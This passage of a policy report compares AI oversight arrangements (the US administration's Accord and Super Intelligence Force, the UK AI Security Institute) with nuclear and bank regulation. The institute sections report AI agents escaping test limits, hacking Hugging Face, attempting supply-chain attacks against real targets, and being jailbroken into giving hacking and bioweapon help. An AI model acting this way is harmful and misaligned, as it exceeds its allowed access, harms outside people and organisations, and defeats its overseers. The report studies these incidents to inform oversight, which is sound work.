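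The administration's case rests on speed and flexibility. Officials went from tense phone calls to export controls within about a day, and withdrew the controls in under three weeks once they were satisfied. A body that needed months to write a rule could not have acted on June 12. Detailed technical requirements could also go out of date quickly, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. The White House denies that it regulates models. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, it warned that oversight of models "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". An official told CNBC in July that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. That claim is hard to reconcile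 with what happened to Fable 5.

The need for speed is a good argument for an emergency power, and many of the critics accept it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic, too, said after the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Under either proposal, the government could have made its June 12 decision just as quickly but would have had to explain it afterward.

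### The Accord of September 29

In the autumn the White House moved toward what Trump called "self-policing". On September 29 he and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, whose models the Center tests, did not sign. The companies promised four layers of controls, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. Dates were not set until December 3, when officials met the signatories, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

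| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep models from hacking systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
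| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams and receive the reports | "Aim to" meet by January 31, 2027 |

The auditors are due to be in place a month before the minimum standards, so for their first weeks they may have little to audit against. The Accord does not name the auditors or specify what they should test, and the companies will hire them.

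Trump described the commitments as "morally binding", but they carry no penalties and no federal agency supervises compliance. President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, and regular meetings between rivals could lead to more.

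The Accord could still do some good. A company that reports to its own board on whether its models break into other people's systems is better run than one that does not, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. But the Accord gives the government very little information. The reports go to each company's directors, and nothing in the four layers entitles officials to read them or would let anyone compare Anthropic's results with Google's. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory reviews, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, MeriTalk reported.

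### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose job includes overseeing the NSA. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks takes part from outside government. The Force is a committee with no testers of its own, and its four leaders all have other full-time jobs.

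The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days from then to report to Trump and Wiles (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. According to Hindustan Times, it is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the harm that too much regulation could do. At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models. It discussed no new laws or rules.

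Two parts of the Force's work could matter for monitoring. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord, and Michael is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The law does not currently require companies to notify the government of such incidents, but the charter reportedly includes the question of whether it should.

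Clayton expects oversight to grow out of dialogue with the companies, and cites the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. These are odd examples for an approach based on dialogue, because Congress created both as permanent bodies with their own expert staff and legal powers to demand records. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained to CNN that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

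### What the companies told the NSA

The limits of relying on disclosure became clear in December. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center, in private talks under way since the summer, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

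heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarizes the Financial Times, describes a narrower request, made to two companies. The NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to do such research only through small, tightly defined teams working closely with the agency. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a discovery and that it was new and valid, while seeing no immediate danger. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that each had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

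Voluntary cooperation partly worked here. Companies with no known legal duty to report a dangerous finding took it to an agency that was likely to ask them to stop, and the finding stayed secret for months. But if another developer had made the same discovery and kept quiet, officials would have had no obvious way to find out. The June framework would probably have missed it, because its tests measure hacking ability in a nearly finished model over 30 days, and this discovery came out of the companies' own research. The legal duty that the Force is considering might not help either, because it covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, not mathematical results.

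VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he does not name. If so, the NSA may be the closest thing the United States has to a capability monitor. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. Developers do not fund it, and after June few companies would readily refuse it access.

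The NSA would still make a poor independent monitor. Its findings are secret, so neither the public nor most of Congress could check whether a president had overruled them. The agency is also a customer of Anthropic, and Chatham House notes that the company's engineers reportedly help it use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries. An agency that depends on a developer's engineers has a reason to be lenient with that developer. It may also prefer that a powerful hacking model stay in few hands, whatever tests show about the model's safety.

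## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has a civilian body that tests many of the models the NSA tests and publishes much of what it finds. Rishi Sunak's government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a taxpayer-funded research organization inside a government department. It has no statutory power over developers, so it cannot demand a model, fine a company or delay a release.

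A prime minister can also move the institute in a reshuffle. Andy Burnham took office in July 2026 and within weeks broke up the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute passed to the part of the Cabinet Office that serves the prime minister directly. That office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, is meant to unlock growth and spread AI through the public sector. The institute's testers now have a short route to the prime minister, but they work alongside people whose job is to promote the technology they test.

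### Money and staff

AISI says its budget is £66 million a year. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a May 2026 New York Times report, converts the government's total backing of £360 million to about $480 million. At that rate, AISI's annual budget is about $88 million, nearly nine times the US Center's annual appropriation and almost six times the Center's 2026 budget with the loan included.

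The gap is about to widen because the October 2026 Budget gave the institute another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If the government spread that over three years, the annual budget would reach about £106 million. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, had lobbied for an increase and counted this one as a win in its *Budget Bytes*. Like OpenAI's support for the US Center, this suggests that the industry does not find a testing body without powers very threatening.

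The institute has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024, and also employs policy and operations staff. The New York Times figure of roughly 100 employees probably includes only technical staff. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, so it can run large experiments without asking an AI developer for computing power.

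Many of the institute's senior staff came from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until Henry de Zoete took over in 2026, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

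The institute's page introducing its staff gives neither pay scales nor conflict-of-interest rules, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a former OpenAI employee may test OpenAI's models, or how soon a tester may leave for Anthropic. General government rules cover some senior moves, but a case in the summer of 2026 made members of Parliament doubt them. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Clifford then resigned from ARIA, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the government would review its rules on such moves. Clifford's post was not at the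 institute, but its staff are at least as attractive to the same employers.

The institute's influence has also rested heavily on Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team and was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains vice-chair and an adviser to the Taskforce, and holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

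### What it has tested

In its first two years the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute was the only government organization outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The institute also tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute's work is full capability monitoring because it has repeated similar measurements for long enough to show a trend.

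The institute's hardest test is Zero Energy, the simulated company network described earlier. The institute published the results on December 1, 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security design, and the testers ran every attempt with the internet disconnected.

| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
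| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Engadget reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would have such a streak about one time in 20. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, is too large to be due to chance.

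The institute concluded that both newer models can take over a small, hardened network without human help. It was struck by their methods. According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which no model had done on the institute's earlier simulated networks. The institute thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

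The institute also noted that the network had no cloud services or real users and that its software was missing recent months' updates. A real attacker would also have to get past the safeguards on the public models, gain a first foothold, and outpace any security team that was watching. The most important limit is the setup error that let the models start further inside the network than intended, so the test shows little about how they would break in from outside. The institute plans a new version with separate starting points inside and outside the network.

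At the median price, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, which is very little compared with the five months of work it took to build the test. Now that two models have perfect scores, Zero Energy can distinguish them only by time and cost, and it will distinguish their successors even less well. A monitor in this field therefore spends most of its effort replacing tests that have become too easy for the models.

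The institute's testing can also do harm. In 2026 it ran seven models through 122 attempts on two simulated networks, and discovered that some agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations outside the test. One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). AISI disclosed the incident itself, and in October it published an investigation and an account of the security changes it had made, with more still to do. A new American monitor would face the same danger and would need secure test environments before it ran many tests.

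### How the findings reach companies and ministers

Davies's team looks for ways past a model's safeguards and reports them to the developer. In the spring of 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT. For another chatbot, it used a program to send thousands of prompts until the model produced instructions for a biological weapon. Davies told the New York Times that developers "try to fix it, report something back to us." Through this exchange, the institute's findings appear in the safety documents, often called system cards, that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models. The companies get free testing from specialists they might otherwise have to hire. The institute has also signed research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

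Within government, the institute's findings are shared mainly through the NCSC, which issued advice to British organizations alongside the Zero Energy results. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Haigh also used the institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind to predict that they would match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

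The prime minister also listens to the institute. In late November it warned Burnham by letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on November 30 and had the institute publish it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and that the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. The US Center had to stop publishing in the same year and has no comparable record.

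### Whose permission it needs

The Treasury pays for the institute, so no developer can cut its funding. The Budget introduced a different arrangement for a new £165 million biosecurity program, which is to receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. A program that receives more from developers in kind than from the state in cash has a reason to keep them happy, and ministers would be unwise to extend the arrangement to the institute.

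The institute's published work suggests that the companies whose models it tests do not control it. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It has also criticized Anthropic's models. But outsiders can't tell whether it agreed to leave anything out of its reports. Even without a contractual veto, a tester that depends on companies' goodwill has to weigh each embarrassing report against the risk of losing access to their next model.

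The institute's clearest weakness is its access to models. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting the institute test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organizations did get access. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to a set of US organizations.

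Later that month, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relayed a fuller explanation from Politico. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems first, and described this as its policy for every new frontier model. By September 25, Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. British officials worried about a wider protectionist turn among American companies.

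The request did not end cooperation. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and its December results for GPT-6.2 Astra came from a version without safeguards, which OpenAI must have helped to arrange. But the episode shows that the institute needs permission from the developer and, in practice, from the developer's home government, while an American monitor would need only the developer's.

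Members of Parliament have also had trouble getting access to the institute itself. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute did not confirm a July request until September, when it offered a date on which members would be away.

### Voluntary access or legal powers

De Zoete defended the voluntary system in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September, writing that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that mark jumps in capability across the industry. In a Reuters interview quoted in IT Pro's *Reports*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it. The strongest evidence for their view is that companies have lent the institute models without safeguards and taken its advice on repairs. A company that handed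 over a model only because the law required it might well do so late and with little help.

The critics want companies to have legal duties. Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that more than a year had passed without a bill. The article proposes making the institute the regulator and having it enforce a ban on superintelligence. That goes much further than compulsory testing, and it would give companies good reason to stop being open with the institute's testers. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

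For more than a year, ministers have avoided saying directly whether the institute should have statutory powers. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered a question about such powers by saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to require testing before release if that seemed likely to help. At the end of November Burnham was still asking companies to be open and offering them the institute's services.

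De Zoete's defense is weaker than it sounds, because access to "a range" of the important models lets developers decide which ones to withhold. Mythos 5.1 was the kind of model a monitor exists to test. But a British law might not have secured access to it, since Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain and could have kept it off the market there until the Americans were satisfied. Congress would not face this problem, because the leading developers that withheld models from London are American companies, and a US duty to admit a government tester would bind them wherever they sold.

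## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the right to enter the facilities it regulates, which AI testers lack. It licenses and inspects about 95 working reactors, keeps inspectors at every plant, and collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it oversees. Those fees have given the companies little influence over the NRC. Congress and, since 2025, the president have had far more influence over it.

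### Why Congress split the old agency

For 20 years the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own scientists, were accusing it of playing down doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems to avoid delaying the industry. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Research and promotion went to a new energy agency, later part of the Department of Energy, and regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The US Center's 2026 mandate combines two similar jobs, testing American AI models and defending their makers abroad.

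The NRC opened in January 1975, three months after President Ford signed the act. It could start so quickly because it inherited the old agency's regulatory staff, rules and licenses.

Five commissioners run the NRC. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and the president picks one as chair. Each serves a five-year term, one term ends every year, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A new president should therefore need some time to change the majority. The statute allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NRC publishes its inspection reports and the commissioners' written votes, and its inspector general investigates the agency's conduct.

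### Fees that the industry cannot refuse

Congress sets the NRC's budget each year, and the NRC must recover nearly all of it from the companies it regulates, except for some work that Congress has taxpayers fund. The budget for fiscal year 2026 is $971.5 million, of which fees are to cover $818.8 million, or 84%, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). In 2004 the share was about 87%.

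| Source | Amount in 2026 | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Service fees | $188.2 million | Work for a particular company, such as reviewing its application, mostly at $337 an hour |
| Annual fees | $630.6 million | Everything else the NRC must recover, spread across license holders |
| Taxpayers | $152.6 million | Excluded work, such as homeland security and support for state regulators |

A nuclear plant owner that dislikes an inspection report cannot withhold the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fee or take its license to another regulator. The auditors that AI companies are to hire under the White House Accord will have no such protection, and could lose their contracts if they displease their clients.

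The NRC does not earn more by reviewing applications slowly, because Congress sets its budget. If reviewers spend an extra 10,000 hours on one application, the applicant pays about $3.4 million more, and the annual fees of all the other license holders fall by the same amount in total. The applicant has a fair complaint about the bill, and a busy agency may find it easier to defend its budget. President Trump's 2025 order on the NRC suggested that hourly billing and long reviews served to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development", as quoted in Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), but the fee rule does not support the claim about maximizing fees.

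Companies that want a weaker regulator have to lobby Congress, which has sometimes responded. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, whose subcommittee wrote the NRC's budget, threatened to cut it by about a third unless the agency changed how it regulated existing plants. Two years later the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which concentrates inspections on the equipment and activities the agency considers riskiest.

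### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Atomic Energy Commission began a trial of on-site inspectors in June 1974. The NRC adopted the practice in 1977 and placed 20 inspectors the following year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC sped up the placements, and by 1981 it had inspectors at every operating site. Each plant now has at least two of these resident inspectors, and the NRC employed about 150 in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety complaints from employees. Under NRC guidance, they should spend at least 50 hours a year at the site late at night, on weekends or on holidays.

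A nuclear plant's owner must give NRC inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of the plant's regular employees, once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules, according to the regulation's text on FindLaw. The owner must also provide an on-site office, with a suggested size of 250 square feet, and the NRC supplies the furniture and telephones. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Some lawmakers want to place evaluators inside AI companies under a similar arrangement.

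An inspector who spends years among the same engineers may come to see things their way. According to a 1997 NRC staff paper, objectivity has been a main concern since the program began. The NRC limits an inspector to seven years at one plant, discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees, and requires them to disclose existing relationships. General federal ethics rules forbid most gifts from a regulated company worth more than $20 at a time or $50 a year. The NRC's own rules bar covered employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in listed nuclear companies.

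Supervisors also check for bias. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, revised in March 2025, tells them to assess each inspector's objectivity annually and to send resident inspectors to another site for at least one week a year. Hostility to a company also counts as a loss of objectivity. The manual doesn't limit an inspector's total years in the job, so inspectors can spend their careers in it by moving between plants. This arrangement would be harder to copy in AI because inspectors would have only a handful of frontier developers to rotate between.

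### The industry's own inspectors

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. By the end of that year, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they fund. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies. The team grades the plant and reports to its management. The grades are not public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer can charge a poorly rated plant more.

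Confidentiality makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes to visitors from another company, but it also limits what the government can tell the public. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington let the NRC withhold the Institute's safety reports from a campaign group, partly because the Institute had provided them voluntarily. An AI monitor that gets its information by agreement could face similar limits on what it may release.

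The Institute is a better model for the White House Accord than for a government monitor. But a utility that ignores the Institute still has to deal with a regulator that can shut its plant, while a developer that ignores the Accord faces no equivalent regulator.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found the most serious safety problem at an American reactor since Three Mile Island, which both the resident inspectors and the Institute had missed. Acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the six-inch steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative arm, explains that the core would probably have melted if the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed.

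The cause was a slow leak. Water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The water escaped through cracks in the metal tubes, or nozzles, that pass through the lid, and the acid corroded the steel for at least four years. There were plenty of signs, including boric acid on the building's air coolers, which the owner, FirstEnergy, had to clean off 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors also clogged hundreds of times, some of them with rust.

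The NRC's resident inspectors knew about much of this but did not recognize what it meant. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of them photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid in 2000. The inspector did not remember them but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time. The regional inspector who oversaw the plant's maintenance that year had not heard of the NRC's bulletins on boric acid. The agency also inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer, and it had left a post responsible for the plant vacant for months. Even with unfettered access, AI evaluators stationed at a developer would run the same risk of seeing a problem without recognizing it.

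#### The postponed inspection

In August 2001, after inspections had found dangerous cracks in the nozzles of a South Carolina plant, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to check theirs by December 31 or justify a delay. The check required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled its reactor in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor, and on November 21 a senior official sent it to the commissioners for information. A week later FirstEnergy offered to take a few precautions and shut down by February 16, 2002, and the NRC dropped the order.

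The staff relied partly on a risk calculation. They put the chance that a nozzle would break loose and start a major leak at 1 in 50 a year, and used FirstEnergy's estimate that such a leak would damage the core one time in 370. Multiplying the two gave a yearly risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500. They put the risk for the seven extra weeks at 1 in 200,000, although a proportional share of the yearly figure would be nearer 1 in 140,000. GAO's consultants found that the calculation left out corrosion, which French plants had already found, and that the uncertainty was probably too great for the number to be of much use. Even the flawed estimate exceeded the risk that the NRC generally accepts.

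The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reported in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The company had warned that an early shutdown would be expensive and might cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. Bell linked the decision to an official NRC goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated. He also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before they would close a plant, which they could get only by closing it.

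Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003) that four of the five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the expert staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern in the short delay, that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and that nobody at the NRC had known about the cavity.

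GAO could not settle the argument about money, because the NRC had not documented the key meetings and sent FirstEnergy its reasons a year late. Meserve's defense is sound on the cracks. But the staff had asked only about cracks, although the acid was the greater danger, and one of the two numbers in their sum came from FirstEnergy, which wanted the delay. FirstEnergy did not need control over the NRC's budget to influence the decision, because it had a plausible case and better information, and the NRC was reluctant to impose a cost it could not prove necessary. An AI monitor that tells officials a model is too dangerous to release will face the same pressures, with much more money at stake.

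The delay did not cause an accident. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have held for another 2 to 13 months. The repairs and two years of replacement power cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, far more than the early shutdown it had tried to avoid.

### Did the NRC strangle nuclear power?

Many people in the industry have the opposite complaint, that the NRC has been so cautious that it stopped the country from building reactors. According to Trump's 2025 order, the United States authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, the country's largest nuclear operator, said at the signing that regulatory delay was the industry's biggest problem, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.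 He complained of "answering silly questions, not the important ones".

The dates alone don't show that the NRC caused the decline in reactor construction, since the good years in the order's count include the agency's first three. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and utilities were canceling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. More recently, cheap natural gas has made it hard for nuclear plants to compete, and owners have closed about a dozen working reactors that already had licenses.

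The best evidence against the charge comes from the last wave of applications, when a license was clearly not the only obstacle to building a reactor. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large new reactors. Utilities finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and at enormous cost. They abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never seriously began the other ten.

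The critics still have a point about speed. Since the order, the NRC has renewed the Robinson plant's license in under 12 months, its fastest such review, and has finished a licensing framework for new types of reactor about 21 months before the deadline Congress set. If the quality of this work held up, the older timetables were much longer than necessary. Safety rules can also add to construction costs long after an owner has its license, so the 14 licenses do not rule out regulation as a partial cause of the stagnation. Overregulation probably explains part of the stagnation and economics most of it.

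The dispute matters for AI because it underlies the usual objection to a standalone AI commission modeled on the NRC. The objection applies most strongly to a body that must approve a product before anyone can use it. A monitor that only tests and reports could annoy a developer by being slow but could not keep a model off the market.

### The NRC since 2024

Congress responded to the complaint first, with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024 with support from both parties. The act lowered the hourly rate that developers of advanced reactors pay and moved some of the cost to taxpayers. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. An NRC (2026) press release now describes the agency's job as including "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society", which is close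 to a job that Congress took away from the regulator in 1974.

Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed May 23, 2025, went much further. It told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, and cap its review fees. It also pressed the agency to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. The White House budget office can now review reactor safety rules, which it did not do in the past, according to the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026).

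On the day Trump signed the order, the White House said it would not remove or replace any commissioner. Three weeks later, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had been chairman under Biden and had about four years left in his term, without giving any of the reasons the statute requires. The inspectors kept their right of entry and the companies kept paying their fees, but neither could protect a commissioner from dismissal by the president.

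Ho Nieh joined the NRC's leadership in December 2025 and has been chairman since January 2026. He is a former resident inspector who later worked for Southern Nuclear, the company that operates Vogtle.

#### Fewer inspections

In March 2026 the commissioners cut routine inspection hours by 38%. Resources for security inspections fall by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plant owners will lead the mock attacks that test their guards, with the NRC observing. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. If the 38% cut applies to the recent average of about 1,900 hours a year, a plant will get fewer than 1,200.

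The NRC argues that 25 years of data show plants have become safer, and that some inspections take many hours and find almost nothing. An NRC official told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning "don't yield a lot of findings" because the companies run those programs well. The NRC may be right. An NRC employee who worried about missed problems told Nilsen that another major accident was still unlikely.

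But a lack of findings is weak evidence, for the same reason that a low score on a capability test is. The NRC gave Davis-Besse its best rating, green, on everything from the start of the new oversight process in 2000 until workers found the hole. That process also kept minor problems, including the leaks and the rust, out of inspection reports. The 2026 changes will again reduce how many minor findings inspectors write down, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, and will move some inspections off site. The NRC should at least keep a searchable record of small anomalies, whatever it decides about penalties.

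The agency is losing experienced people too. Its 2026 budget assumes about 121 fewer staff in direct safety work, mostly because of resignations. This drop is the main reason the hourly fee rose from $318 to $337. The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs in 2027, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the NRC had lost its most experienced people and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that in November the NRC narrowed the work of its outside panel of safety experts and ended the panel's regular reviews of the agency's research.

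Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks Trump's orders have "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, says the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. She points to Japan, where courts blamed collusion between the government and the plant's owner for the failures behind the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The comparison is a little strong, since the NRC still has inspectors at every plant and usable legal powers. But its commissioners now know that a president may dismiss them without stating a reason, so they will find it hard to defend an unpopular shutdown.

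In September Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the panels that write the NRC's budget, sent Nieh a list of 17 demands, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They asked for the evidence behind 27 rule changes and every internal objection staff had filed. From January 2027 their party will control the committees that approve the NRC's funding.

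## Bank supervisors

The government also stations examiners inside the largest American banks. Their work is closer to capability monitoring than nuclear inspectors' work is, because they follow a company's condition from month to month and score it on the same scale as its rivals. In one notorious case, industry money weakened a bank supervisory agency, which was funded by fees from companies that could leave it for another agency. Congress eventually abolished it.

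### What examiners may see and say

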